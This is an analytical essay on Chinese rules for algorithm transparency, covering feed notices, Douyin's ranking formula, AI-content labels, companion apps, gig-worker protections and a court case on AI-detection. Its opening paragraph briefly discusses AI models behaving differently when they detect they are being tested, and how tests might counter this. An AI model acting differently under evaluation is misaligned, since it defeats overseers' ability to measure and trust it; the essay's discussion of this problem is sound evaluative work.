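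A deeper problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, a risk that Version 3.0 of TC260's Safety Governance Framework acknowledges. Adding more questions of the same kind would not solve this. Examining the model's internal workings might help in principle, but it is too early to set a pass mark for this while researchers still struggle to explain individual answers. It would be easier to set a separate threshold for each risk, use much larger samples for the most serious risks and include questions the company has not seen. These changes would remove several weaknesses in the present tests.

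Test results also become outdated. After an "important" update the company must organise a new in-house assessment, but the standard does not define "important" or require officials to repeat their own tests. The question banks also suit chatbots better than agents that act on a user's behalf, because they can test whether an agent writes something unlawful but not whether it deletes the wrong files.

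## What platforms and AI services must tell their users

Companies must give their users a general notice about how recommendations work and some control over personalisation, and must warn them when a video, a text or a conversation partner is artificial.

### Notices about how a feed works

In August 2025, Beijing's internet regulator ordered large platforms to publish the outline that Article 16 of the Algorithm Provisions requires. It also collected their notices in one section of its WeChat account, so users can now compare them without searching through each app's settings. MLex lists the first six platforms as Douyin, the short-video app Kuaishou, the search company Baidu, Weibo, the food delivery platform Meituan and the ride-hailing app Didi. Meituan's and Didi's algorithms matter at least as much to couriers and drivers as to customers.

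The video site Youku, the map app Amap (高德) and the live-shopping app Diantao (点淘), all part of the Alibaba group, give users notices about their algorithms, for example. Each notice has a few sentences on every algorithm's principle, mechanism, field of use and purpose.

Users learn almost nothing from the stated purposes. Youku's feed is meant "to show users audiovisual content", Amap's "to show users points of interest on the map", and Diantao's to show livestreams or videos. None of these descriptions includes what the feed is built to maximise.

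The descriptions of mechanisms are a little more informative. Youku uses a model to predict the preferences of groups of people, ranks content to match, and adjusts the results as users browse. It also spreads out similar items to avoid "excessive concentration of the same type of content". Amap and Diantao use that phrase word for word. The three apps share an owner, so the overlap may come from a common template and doesn't show copying across the industry. But the notices give readers hardly any sign that a map and a live-shopping app rank things by quite different criteria, as they presumably do.

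A Youku user could predict from the notice that watching crime dramas will bring her more of them, with some other programmes mixed in, but she could have guessed that without reading it. She could not tell from it whether finishing an episode counts for more than searching for one, or whether Youku favours shows it has paid for.

Youku's description of its trending searches is much better. The company counts the searches for each term on the previous calendar day and displays the top 30. A user can work out that a show that becomes popular this morning will not appear on the list until tomorrow, and anyone who had the counts could reproduce the list. The public doesn't have the counts, and Youku doesn't mention whether staff ever remove a term. Still, the description shows that a company can be brief and precise, at least when the algorithm is simple.

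Youku is also fairly open about moderation. It tells users that its algorithm can take down a video without human review if the model's confidence score for a violation is high, and that a person reviews cases with lower scores. It does not tell them how high the score must be for automatic removal.

Other platforms have added explanations inside the product. The reporter Wang Xiaowei (王小伟, 2025) surveyed the platforms' disclosures in *平台算法从"黑箱"走向透明* and found that Weibo had begun attaching short explanatory labels to terms on its trending list. More people will probably see these labels than open a notice.

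### Douyin's ranking formula

Douyin has disclosed more than most platforms. In January 2025, during a national campaign against the misuse of algorithms, it promised ten transparency measures, including a "safety and trust center", according to Global Times' *Douyin to launch safety & trust center to boost algorithm transparency* (2025). The centre's website opened that March. It describes recommendation as "a mathematical modelling process" that links users' behaviour to features of the content without understanding the content, according to Feng's *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*.

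Douyin also uses the website to deny that its app spies on people, though it concedes that they may feel watched when they search for pet food in one app and then see advertisements for it in another. TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025) notes that Li Liang, a Douyin vice president, had already rejected the idea that the app's recommendations create filter bubbles.

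The most useful disclosure is the formula Douyin uses to score each candidate video. Cognitive Technology Team's *Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*, a condensed repost of a page from the website, gives it as the predicted probability that a user takes an action, multiplied by the value of that action. The actions include liking, saving, sharing, following, tapping the author's picture and lingering over the comments. Some actions, such as marking a video as disliked, have negative values. Douyin shows the video with the highest score.

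TikTok appears to work similarly. *What Makes TikTok Tick* describes an internal document that an employee leaked to The New York Times. The document contained the same kind of formula, which added up the products for several actions.

Suppose that Douyin also adds them up, and that it is choosing between a comic clip and a longer cooking lesson for one viewer. All the numbers here are invented:

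| Action | Value of the action | Chance for the comic clip | Chance for the cooking lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end | 1 | 60% | 25% |
| Likes | 2 | 10% | 8% |
| Saves | 5 | 1% | 6% |
| Marks as disliked | −10 | 2% | 1% |

The scores are:

- Comic clip: (0.60 × 1) + (0.10 × 2) + (0.01 × 5) − (0.02 × 10) = 0.65
- Cooking lesson: (0.25 × 1) + (0.08 × 2) + (0.06 × 5) − (0.01 × 10) = 0.61

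The viewer gets the comic clip. If Douyin raised the value of a save from 5 to 8, the clip's score would rise to 0.68 and the lesson's to 0.79, so she would get the cooking lesson instead. Her tastes and the model's predictions about her are the same in both cases. With these numbers, the order changes once a save is worth more than 5.8.

Douyin has not published the real weights in its formula, so a viewer who knows the formula still cannot predict which video will come first. She can, however, predict the direction of some effects. For example, marking a video as disliked should count against similar videos, and saving one should count in their favor. That is more than she could learn from Youku's notice, and probably the most she can learn from a formula without its weights.

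The values also reflect more than the viewer's interests. According to the repost, fewer people finish medium-length videos, so good ones would lose out if Douyin considered only the chance of interaction. The company adjusts for this, and also takes account of creators' earnings and the health of the platform's "ecosystem". These may be good reasons to move a video up or down, but they are editorial and commercial choices, and Douyin does not disclose how much each one counts.

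In March 2026 Douyin added an interactive demonstration of its recommendation system. Huanqiu (环球网, 2026), a news site, described it in an article that reads much like publicity. Visitors can watch the system match an imaginary user with videos, turn a clock to see how recommendations change with the time of day, and move a slider that adds randomness to make a monotonous list more varied. The demonstration teaches the principle well, but visitors cannot load their own history to find out why they are shown, for example, so many cooking videos.

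Few people have visited the website. It had passed 2 million visits in just under a year, while Douyin has more than 600 million daily users, according to Feng. Even if every visit came from a different person, only about one user in 300 would have visited.

### Switching off personalisation and editing tags

Under Article 17 of the Algorithm Provisions, in DigiChina's translation, a company must offer users either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch off algorithmic recommendation. If a user switches it off, the company must stop the recommendations at once.

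When a user switches off personalisation, a video app still has to choose what to show her, and it might choose by popularity, date or location instead of her history. The article does not specify what should replace the personalised ranking, so a company could comply by offering a feed so dull that most people switch personalisation back on.

Amap's search function gives users a good alternative to results based on their personal profile. They can sort places by distance or by reviews, and both are rules they can understand and check. The switch for Amap's personalised recommendations is harder to find. It is under "My" > "Settings" > "About Amap" > "Privacy settings", and in its notice Amap tells users who cannot find it to contact customer service.

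Editing tags probably does less than users expect. Helen Toner made this point about the 2021 draft, and Douyin's formula supports it. If the feed ranks videos by predicted actions, and predicts those actions from past behaviour, a viewer who deletes a "cooking" tag but still watches cooking clips to the end may keep getting them. A tag editor can also mislead users about the system, because a short list of interests is much easier to read than what the model has learned about them.

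Regulators have nevertheless pushed platforms to improve these tools. Cai Ming (蔡明), of the law firm Guantao, goes through the checklist for the 2024–25 campaign in *"清朗行动"视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. To deal with narrow feeds and compulsive use, platforms had to address users' choice of interests, the management of their tags, the results of anti-addiction measures, and the protection of personal information.

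New features followed within months. Douyin let users review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences, as Dou (2025) reported in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*. The social shopping app Xiaohongshu launched a similar tool and an "Explore More" button to leave a narrow feed in one click. These features seem more practical than a list of tags, since people can recognise a video they regret watching more easily than judge a category.

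A CAC official said in May 2025 that some of the features were ineffective, that recommended content was still low in quality, and that feeds fell short of public expectations. This admission is fairly credible because the regulator had every reason to present its campaign as a success.

### Does switching off make a difference?

The best evidence comes from a 2022 field experiment, reported in *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022). The researchers paid some Douyin users to go without personalisation for four weeks and others to stop using the app altogether, and compared both with a control group. They used surveys, screen-time records from participants' phones and direct observation of Douyin accounts, according to the trial's registration, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022).

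People who had gone without personalisation used Douyin less after the four weeks. They also reported working or studying more efficiently and thought worse of the app. Those who had given up Douyin entirely went back to their old habits and had lower mental health scores. Neither group changed in cognitive ability or in how polarised its opinions were.

The difference in later use suggests that a duller feed may weaken a habit more than a complete break does. This is decent evidence that the off switch could help people who want to watch less. According to the registration, however, the treatment was logging out of one's account, which is more drastic than using the switch. Logging out presumably also removes the accounts a user follows and the ability to comment, which may explain some of the effect.

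The result on polarisation is harder to interpret, because four weeks is a short time for opinions to change and a feed can become more varied without changing anyone's politics. It offers little evidence that switching off personalisation will quickly broaden people's views. Li Liang could cite the result in Douyin's defence, though it would not prove that the feed is varied.

Because the researchers paid people to take part, the experiment also cannot show how many would switch off personalized recommendations on their own. *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) describes a trial that three Peking University researchers planned on this question, with 1,200 users in three equal groups. One group would first read that switching off helps prevent overuse, another that it broadens their sources of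 information, and the control group would read something irrelevant of similar length. A week later the first two groups would swap messages. Participants would upload screenshots of the setting so the researchers could check it.

The registry entry contains no results. The researchers calculated that the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about ten percentage points or more in the share of people who switch off. It could easily miss the effect of a message that persuaded one user in twenty, which on Douyin would be about 30 million people a day.

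Surveys are weaker evidence than experiments here. Qu and Xu used a survey in 2026 to study how transparent people think algorithms are and how narrow their information diets are. Perceived transparency differs from disclosure, because a user may find a platform open after seeing a friendly animation, or closed because she never found the notice. A correlation between the two survey measures would not show which causes the other. Curious people may both read about algorithms and seek out varied content, so a better notice might do nothing for anyone else. To test whether notices affect what people watch, researchers would have to give different notices to randomly chosen users and record what they watched.

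### Labels on AI-generated content

The visible and hidden labels required since September 2025 are also meant to show viewers whether what they are watching is real.

The standard GB 45438-2025 sets the form of the visible label. The label must contain "AI" or the Chinese term for it, and a word meaning "generated" or "synthesised". On a picture, the height of the lettering must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side. On a video, the label must stay on screen for at least two seconds. An audio clip can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

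The hidden label in the file's metadata records that the content is AI-generated, which company produced it, and a number for the item. When somebody uploads the file, the platform has to check the metadata and tell viewers one of three things:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata showing that the content is AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares that AI made it | The content may be AI-generated |
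| No metadata or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

The wording reflects how sure the platform is, which is more honest than using a single label for everything. But metadata, the strongest evidence, is easy to lose. A screen recording of an AI video does not normally contain the original metadata, so the platform has to rely on the uploader's honesty or its own detection software. The labelling measures forbid people to remove or forge labels maliciously. They also let users ask a provider for content without the visible label, as long as the provider explains the user's duty to label it and keeps a record for at least six months.

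In September 2026 Beijing's internet regulator reported that 68 large technology companies in the city used both kinds of label and could mostly recognise each other's. The companies had labelled 597 billion items when generating them and more than 800 million when distributing them, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026).

These totals show a lot of activity but not how well the labels work. Companies added roughly one label at distribution for every 750 at generation. Much of what people generate probably never gets posted, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that platforms missed anything. The regulator's totals don't show what share of the AI content on Douyin or Weibo has no label, or how often platforms label human-made content as AI-generated, and both figures are needed to judge the system.

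### AI companions

Under rules in force since 15 July 2026, the provider of a companion app must make clear to users that the character they are talking to is a machine. Such a character may remember a user's birthday, ask about her day and say it misses her.

The draft that the CAC released for comment in December 2025 proposed that providers prominently notify users that they are dealing with AI. Pop-ups would remind users of this when they first use the service, when they log in again, and when they show signs of depending on it too much. After two hours of continuous use, another pop-up would suggest a break. Providers would also have to carry out a security assessment when they launch a covered service, when they make major changes to it, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

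An app that reached one in every 10,000 people in China would pass the lower figure, so the draft would have covered many products while they were still niche.

The proposed reminder that the character is artificial would prevent deception, but most people who download a companion app already know they will be talking to an AI. The two-hour reminder is aimed at dependence, which can develop in users who are not deceived. Neither would tell users whether the company trains the character to keep them talking. The notices about feeds have the same gap, but it may matter more here, because a lonely user could mistake the character's attempts to prolong a conversation for affection.

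### How much can a company keep secret?

Companies have reasonable grounds for withholding some details. A competitor could copy ranking weights that took years of experiments to find. Creators could also exploit the weights. If they knew that a save counted eight times as much as a completed view, many would end their clips by asking viewers to save them.

Zhao Jingwu (赵精武), who compared users to drivers with no need to know how an engine is built, accepts this reasoning. He writes that publishing an algorithm's principles was never meant to reduce a company's competitive advantage. He also supports third-party audits and a role for users' representatives in designing algorithms. Those ideas are the strongest part of his position, because an auditor could check how Douyin values each action without telling Douyin's competitors.

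But the secrecy argument does not justify notices that disclose as little as Alibaba's. No competitor would gain much from learning that a feed aims to increase watch time. A platform could also rank the main actions by importance, or disclose whether its own earnings affect the order of videos, without giving any numbers. Wang Xiaowei describes transparency as a challenge to some platforms' business models, which suggests that a company may withhold its objective simply because users would dislike it.

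In *促进网络平台健康规范发展*, published in the Party journal *Qiushi*, Yang Dong (杨东, 2026) complains that some platforms' algorithms are still opaque, and links this to narrow feeds, compulsive use and overcharging of regular customers. He wants platforms' duties, including algorithmic transparency, to increase with their user numbers and influence, while small companies keep room to develop. Article 16 makes no such distinction, so an app with a few thousand users must give them the same outline as Douyin.

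The Beijing Internet Court has gone further in a dispute over AI labelling. A user named Tang posted a text he had written himself, and the platform's software classified it as unlabelled AI content. The platform hid the post and barred him from posting. When he sued, the platform argued that its detection algorithm was a technical secret that it did not have to explain. China National Radio (央广网) reported in November 2026 that the court had rejected this defence. Tang could not realistically produce drafts of something he had written on the spot, whereas the platform controlled both the software and its results. The court found that the platform had failed in its duty to give a "moderate" explanation, and ordered it to restore the post and delete the violation from his record.

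The judgment does not require anyone to publish a detection model. The platform might have satisfied the court by pointing to the features of the text that looked machine-written. That would have given Tang something specific to dispute and revealed little to a competitor.

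## Disclosure of algorithms that set pay, orders and prices

Chinese regulators have written more specific rules for dispatch and pricing algorithms than for feeds, because dispatch and pricing can lose people money, whereas a badly ranked feed wastes their time. A courier can lose money because of a bad estimate of a delivery time, and a travel app can charge a customer more if it predicts that she will pay more. But many of these rules restrict what an algorithm may do, and couriers and customers learn little from them about how it works.

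In DigiChina's translation, Article 20 of the Algorithm Provisions requires companies that dispatch work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to establish and improve their algorithms for allocating orders, calculating pay, setting hours and giving rewards or penalties. Article 21 forbids companies to use algorithms to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms on consumers because of their preferences or buying habits. Neither article requires a company to disclose anything. For disclosure, a courier has to rely on the general outline in Article 16 and the individual explanation in Article 17. Because her income depends on orders from an app, she can show the "major influence" that Article 17 requires much more easily than a viewer can.

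Labour officials had already asked for more in July 2021, when eight bodies, including the labour ministry, the Supreme People's Court and the national trade union federation, issued guidelines on platform work (translated in full in Pekingnology's *(New) labor rules for gig workers & Big Tech in China*). Under the guidelines, a platform that writes or changes its algorithms for orders, piece rates, commission, hours or penalties should listen to the union or workers' representatives and publish the outcome. If they ask to negotiate, the platform should give them the information they need. Unlike a notice to users, this would let workers influence an algorithm before it takes effect. But the guidelines only tell officials to "supervise" companies, and they set no penalty.

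In February 2024 the labour ministry published guidelines to deal with long hours and platform rules that were not transparent enough, according to Xinhua's *China publishes guidelines to better protect rights of workers in platform economy* (2024). Since November 2025 a decision by Shenzhen's legislature (深圳市人民代表大会常务委员会, 2025), *关于加强新就业形态劳动者权益保障的决定*, has required the city's internet regulator to guide and supervise how platforms set their algorithm rules. National trial guidelines on negotiating labour rules and algorithms followed in March 2026, as mentioned in Caijing's (财经杂志) *困在算法里的8400万劳动者，将迎来权益保障新规* (2026).

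### The negative list for lifestyle platforms

The CAC's campaign of late 2024 targeted harm to delivery workers and overcharging of loyal customers, among other problems, as TechNode reported in *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024). In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices for platforms to avoid. The list covers food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, e-commerce, online travel and ticketing, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026).

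On 3 February the CAC called in the platforms and told them to move ahead with the trial, Trivium China reported in *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026). Representatives of 19 major platforms attended, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026). Local regulators then ordered large platforms to inspect and correct themselves.

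The CAC announced its first results on 8 May. Fourteen platforms, including Meituan, JD.com, Didi and Taobao, had carried out 63 measures and made 139 commitments, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). The table lists the main ones by problem.

| Problem | What platforms did or promised | Disclosure or change? |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory allocation of orders | Several promised not to assign orders differently because of a worker's gender, age or past order-taking | Limits the algorithm |
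| Tight delivery times | More flexible delivery windows | Changes the algorithm |
| Excessive delivery penalties | An end to most fines for lateness | Changes the penalty rules |
| Unfair prices | No different prices for the same product under identical conditions because of browsing history, willingness to pay, purchasing power, spending records or preferences | Limits the algorithm |
| Unclear prices and weak consent | The travel site Qunar set up a task force to make prices more transparent, strengthen consent to personalised recommendations and improve feedback | Partly disclosure |

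The CAC presented the 63 measures as improvements in both transparency and fairness, but only Qunar's plan clearly offers people more information. That may not matter much to couriers, who gain more from the end of lateness fines than from an explanation of how the platform calculated them.

The promises about allocation are harder to trust without disclosure. A courier who gets few orders one afternoon cannot see what the app offered other couriers, so she cannot tell whether the cause might be her age, the orders she refused last week or low demand. Customers can compare prices by searching for the same hotel room on two phones, but if the prices differ, the platform can say that one customer had a coupon or searched a few minutes later. Some customers have sued over personalised prices, but most would never know that they had paid more.

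The CAC admitted that some platforms had corrected problems selectively and that others would not act until their competitors did. The reluctance is understandable, because a delivery app that gives its couriers ten more minutes will show customers a longer wait and may lose orders to a rival that doesn't. A rule that binds every platform at once would therefore work better than voluntary promises.

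### Platform rules for merchants and shoppers

Since 1 February 2026, merchants and shoppers have had some of the protections that couriers lack. The market regulator and the CAC issued them in *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), measures on the rules of online trading platforms. The measures cover service agreements and trading rules and do not use the word "algorithm". They are relevant because platforms often use software to apply those rules, for example to determine whether a restaurant has cancelled too many orders.

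A platform must now:

- keep its rules on its home page, in a form that people can search and download, along with the versions from the previous three years
- invite public comments before it changes a rule, and have reasonable grounds for rejecting any of them
- publish a change at least seven days before it takes effect, or fifteen if it is extensive and affects important interests of a very large number of users
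- tell a merchant or consumer the facts, reasons and basis for any measure against them
- have a person decide an appeal, on request, if only software has handled it
- tell a merchant how it calculated a penalty.

The duty to give reasons is weakened by its absence from the measures' list of punishable breaches, though officials can still summon the company's managers and demand corrections. The list does include failure to explain how a penalty was calculated, which carries a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no higher law sets another punishment.

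Article 31 bars a platform from using its rules to charge different prices for the same product under the same conditions without the consumer's knowledge. Read alone, it seems to allow different prices if the platform discloses them. The Algorithm Provisions have no such exception, so a platform that posts a notice saying "this price reflects your buying history" might comply with Article 31 and still violate Article 21 of the Provisions. The promises platforms made under the negative list also contain no exception for disclosed differences.

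In June seven ministries added a call for "promoting" transparency of platform algorithms (推动平台算法透明化) to a three-year plan for cooperation between large platforms and smaller firms, according to Yicai (第一财经) in *七部门：推动平台算法透明化* (2026). The plan also calls for clearer rules on how platforms direct traffic and for more reasonable fees. The likely beneficiaries are merchants who want to know why customers do or don't see their shops. But the phrase on transparency does not specify what platforms should disclose or to whom, and a plan of this kind gives merchants no rights they can enforce.

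### The October 2026 draft on platform workers

On 8 October the labour ministry published a 54-article draft of measures on the rights of workers in "new forms of employment", and took comments until 8 November. China Youth Daily (中国青年报, 2026) reported that several ministries drafted the measures together and intend to issue them as a joint departmental rule. Such a rule would bind companies in a way that the earlier guidelines do not.

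The draft covers couriers, ride-hailing and freight drivers, and livestreamers. A trade union survey published in 2023 counted 84 million workers in new forms of employment. Many of them fall between employees and the self-employed, because a platform manages their work but has no full employment relationship with them. The draft protects this middle group too, but excludes people who run their own business through a platform, as Legal Daily (法治日报) explained in *以人为本助力劳动者走出算法之"困"* (2026).

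The draft treats algorithms as workplace rules, like a staff handbook. Shen Jianfeng, a labour law professor and part-time vice-chair of Beijing's trade union federation, told Caijing that both are ways for a company to manage people, whether written in words or in code. Treating algorithms this way brings in duties that labour law already applies to handbooks, such as consultation. Yicai's *让数千万人走出算法之困，新就业形态迎首部专属规章* (2026) lists the rules the draft covers, including those on joining and leaving a platform, task allocation, pay, hours, assessment and appeals.

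| Who | What the draft would give them |
|---|---|
| All workers on the platform | A chance to comment before rules change, and a prominent notice of the results (Article 27); an explanation of the algorithms that affect their rights (Article 28) |
| One worker with a complaint | A reply from a person within 48 hours to objections about pay, hours, assessment or a ban; access to her own work records |
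| Unions and workers' representatives | Collective negotiation over pay, workloads and assessment (Article 25) |
| Government departments | An explanation of the algorithm, and the power to review whether it is reasonable and order corrections (Article 28) |

Article 28 would require companies to explain the algorithm's "basic principles, influencing factors, purpose and intent, and main operating mechanisms", as quoted by Liu Man (刘嫚, 2026) in *首部新就业形态保障规章征求意见，能否让骑手走出算法困境？* (Southern Metropolis Daily). Most of this repeats Article 16 of the Algorithm Provisions. "Influencing factors" is new, and it is the most useful item because a courier who knows which factors count can sometimes do something about them. Article 28 would not require companies to say how much each factor counts.

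Chen Bing (陈兵, 2026), a law professor at Nankai University, argues in *新就业群体权益保障有了可执行清单* that Article 28 turns "explainable" from an engineering term into a legal duty. This slightly overstates the change, since Article 17 of the Provisions already requires some explanations. But under the draft, a courier would no longer have to show that the algorithm has a "major influence" on her before she can expect a general explanation.

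Article 28 also bars companies from basing general targets on clearly abnormal data or on data from rule-breaking, under a principle called *suanfa quzhong* (算法取中), roughly "taking the middle". For example, if nine couriers take 30 minutes to complete a route and a tenth takes 15 by riding against traffic, the platform may not use the tenth courier's time to set the target for everyone.

Article 29 bans discrimination in access to work and in pay. It also requires a person to check the facts and grounds before a company stops a worker's orders, bans an account or demands a fairly large sum in compensation, except in major emergencies involving public safety or the public interest.

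### One lunch order

Suppose a courier accepts an order from a restaurant that is 2 km from the customer on the map, but the only bridge across the river between them makes the ride 5 km. The table shows what she may learn at each step. Some of the current rules it lists are guidelines that do not bind the platform.

| Step | Under present rules | Added by the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | A general outline of how dispatch works | The factors that influence who gets an order |
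| Time estimate | The same kind of outline, and the deadline for this order | The factors behind the estimate |
| Fee | The outcome of consultation on piece rates and commission; her own records of working time and orders | The factors behind her pay; records that she can download and that the company keeps for two years after she leaves |
| Penalty | A response to her objection within the time the platform has promised | A reply from a person within 48 hours, and a human check beforehand if the sum is large |

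At 20 km an hour, 2 km takes the courier 6 minutes and 5 km takes 15. If the platform tells her only that "distance" affects the estimate, she doesn't know which distance it uses, and that determines whether she can arrive on time. Academics quoted by Liu Man want dispatch and assessment to account for real travel distance, closed roads and suspended ferries, and want couriers to have an easy way to report errors. A button for reporting a wrong distance would probably help this courier more than a better description of the model.

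Records are more useful for questions about pay. The existing guideline on rest and pay, *新就业形态劳动者休息和劳动报酬权益保障指引*, calls on platforms to let workers look up complete records of their working time and order time. Working time is the time spent on orders plus an allowance for waiting, preparation and breaks, which the company negotiates with the union or workers' representatives. If a courier earns 300 yuan in a day, spends 50 on her scooter and battery, and has 8 hours of order time and 2 hours of allowance, she makes 25 yuan an hour. Without the allowance, the figure would be about 31 yuan.

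She can compare that with the local minimum wage, which the draft would guarantee after deducting the cost of her own equipment. She can do this without knowing anything about the algorithm, but she still couldn't tell why this order paid less than yesterday's. Chen Bing also warns that a platform could raise pay and fines together, so anyone checking has to look at base pay, commission, subsidies and penalties as a whole.

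The present rules look weakest on penalties for couriers. Caijing reports that a courier in Henan, given the pseudonym Li Ming, arrived at a shop that was open but not taking delivery orders. He cancelled the order, and the platform fined him 50 yuan. It rejected his appeal because his evidence "could not show the merchant's information".

If a delivery pays 6 yuan, Li Ming needed nine to earn back the 50 yuan fine. The national guide to protecting workers' rights, *新就业形态劳动者权益维护服务指南*, already tells platforms to handle such objections fairly and reply within the time they have promised. Under the draft, a person would have to answer him within 48 hours. But 50 yuan is unlikely to count as a large sum, so software could still impose the fine first. The reply might also repeat the same sentence about his evidence. As Xinhua (2026) describes it, the 48-hour rule requires the company to check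 and handle the objection but does not specify what reasons it must give.

A restaurant fined by the same platform has more protection. The platform-rules measures entitle it to know the facts and reasons behind the fine and how the fine was calculated, and to insist that a person decide its appeal.

### Can couriers use what they are told?

The evidence on this is thin and comes mainly from journalists. Li Ming's is a single case, although Caijing also reports that other couriers struggle to win appeals even after a traffic accident, and Liu Man reports complaints about AI rejecting appeals automatically. Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms* (2026) reports that opaque algorithms and one-sided rules have long been among workers' main concerns. These reports suggest that years of outlines and guidelines have not solved the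 problem, but they don't establish how many couriers have read a notice or whether those who did fared better.

The wording of notices probably matters more for algorithms that set pay, orders and prices than for those that run content feeds. In the 2023 union survey, 70.7% of truck drivers had no more than a junior secondary education, and most couriers had a secondary education or less. A paragraph on "multi-objective optimisation" would technically inform these workers but help very few of them.

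Workers also have trouble proving their claims. Hong Guibin, a Shanghai lawyer, told Caijing that platforms usually freeze workers' accounts when they leave, so they have little evidence, and that many workers sign electronic agreements without reading them closely. Shen told National Business Daily (每日经济新闻, 2026) that the draft's rules would make the company responsible for producing work records during the job and for two years afterwards. For a courier in a dispute over pay, this may be more valuable than the right to an explanation.

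Platforms give a more favourable account. Taobao's instant delivery service told Xinhua that it had a nationwide system of courier representatives and held regular regional and national meetings with them. Didi pointed to a committee through which it hears from drivers. Neither company gave an example of an algorithm it had changed as a result, so the representatives' influence is hard to judge.

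Shen doesn't want the draft to regulate algorithms in much detail. He prefers to let workers improve the algorithm through openness, explanations and negotiation, without officials deciding what a good one looks like. Huang Kun, a researcher at a labour institute, also approves of limiting oversight to workplace rules so that it doesn't hold back innovation. Their approach is reasonable where workers can bargain. It does less for a courier who suspects discrimination, because she can see only her own orders, and general explanations won't show her a pattern across couriers.

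Chen Bing's proposal deals with that case better. He would have officials compare samples of orders and pay by district, time of day, gender and length of service. Platforms could provide anonymised logs and a simplified stand-in for the model, and keep their core code secret. The comparison could test the promises made under the negative list, which neither couriers nor the public can check at present. The draft would give the government the power to do this, led by the CAC and its local offices. Hong expects this to stretch the regulators because the large platforms operate across many regions.

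## The individual's right to have an automated decision explained

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) entitles a person to ask why a company's software turned down her loan application. The PIPL ranks above the Algorithm Provisions and applies to banks and employers as well as online platforms. But in the best-documented disputes over algorithms, people have mostly relied on contract, consumer or competition law instead.

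Article 73 of the PIPL defines automated decision-making as using a computer program to automatically analyse a person's habits, interests, or financial, health or credit status, and making a decision based on that analysis (English text in China Justice Observer, *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?*, 2021). Credit scoring clearly fits this definition, but a program that scans posts for banned words may not, because it assesses the post rather than its author.

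### What a claimant has to show

Article 24 contains several separate rights and duties, and they have different conditions.

| Part of Article 24 | What the claimant must show | What the law leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent decisions and fair results | An automated decision used her personal information and was opaque or unfair | How much transparency, and to whom |
| No unreasonable differences in price or terms | She got worse terms than others without a good reason | What is "unreasonable", and who must prove the reason |
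| A choice about personalised marketing | The company sent her automated marketing without a non-personalised option or an easy way to refuse | What counts as "easy" |
| An explanation on request | An automated decision had a major effect on her rights and interests | What is "major", what the explanation must contain, and the deadline |
| Refusal of a purely automated decision | The decision had a major effect and no person took a real part in it | How much human involvement is enough, and what happens after she refuses |

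The marketing right is the easiest to use because it does not require a major effect. It also fills a gap in the earlier law. Zhu Ye searched Baidu for terms such as "weight loss" and "abortion" and then saw related advertisements on other websites. In 2015 a Nanjing appeal court held that this did not infringe her privacy, as Pan Kaiwen (潘凯文) recounts in a note on algorithm compliance. Under the PIPL she could demand an alternative without proving a breach of privacy.

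The word "solely" applies to the right to refuse but not to the right to an explanation. If a bank clerk approves whatever the scoring model recommends, the bank may argue that a person made the decision, so the applicant cannot refuse it. The applicant can still argue that the decision was made by automated means and ask for the reasons.

In *Algorithm explanation rights* (2024), Ben Zhaoqing finds it unclear who may request an explanation, when they may do so, and what it must contain. An Jincheng also considers the provision too general. EU law has a comparable right to information about the logic of automated decisions, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

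The meaning of "major effect" is also disputed. Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu (温世扬、朱浩宇, 2024), of Wuhan University, argue in *从消费者权到个人信息保护* that personalised prices and marketing should count as major effects, because the same article covers them. This reading would help shoppers, but it is broader than the text supports. If every personalised advertisement had a major effect, the condition would exclude very little, and the separate marketing right would be largely unnecessary.

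A claimant should probably ask the company for an explanation before she sues. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reports a ruling that a person may sue over access or deletion only after the company has refused her request. Morgan Lewis' *Chinese Court Concluded Landmark Case on Cross Border Transfer of Personal Information* (2024) describes a case in which the court let a claimant rely directly on the rights to know and to decide. The Article 24 right to "request" an explanation looks more like the right of access, but neither ruling settles the point.

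### How Tang won without getting an explanation

The clearest judgment on explaining an algorithm's decision concerns Tang, whose post a platform judged to be AI-written. The Beijing Internet Court (北京互联网法院) published its summary of the case in September 2025 as one of eight typical cases on AI. Typical cases give other courts authoritative guidance but do not bind them, according to China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*.

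The post was a little over 200 characters of advice about holiday jobs and learning to drive. The platform hid it, barred Tang from posting for a day and rejected his appeal, so he sued for breach of contract.

The court accepted that the platform could check posts for AI content because the platform's labelling rules were part of its contract with users. It held that a user would normally have to offer some initial evidence of authorship, such as a draft or source file. But because Tang had written on the spot and the platform controlled the detection tool, the court required the platform to prove or explain its finding.

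The platform submitted its algorithm filing, but the court could not confirm that the filing was related to the dispute. A filing may show that a company described an algorithm to the regulator, but not that the algorithm judged a particular post correctly.

The platform's human review did not help its case either. Its reviewers looked for very obvious signs of human emotion, which advice about driving lessons often lacks even when a person wrote it. The court found this standard neither scientific nor persuasive.

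The platform appealed against the order to restore the post and clear Tang's record, but then withdrew, which made the judgment final.

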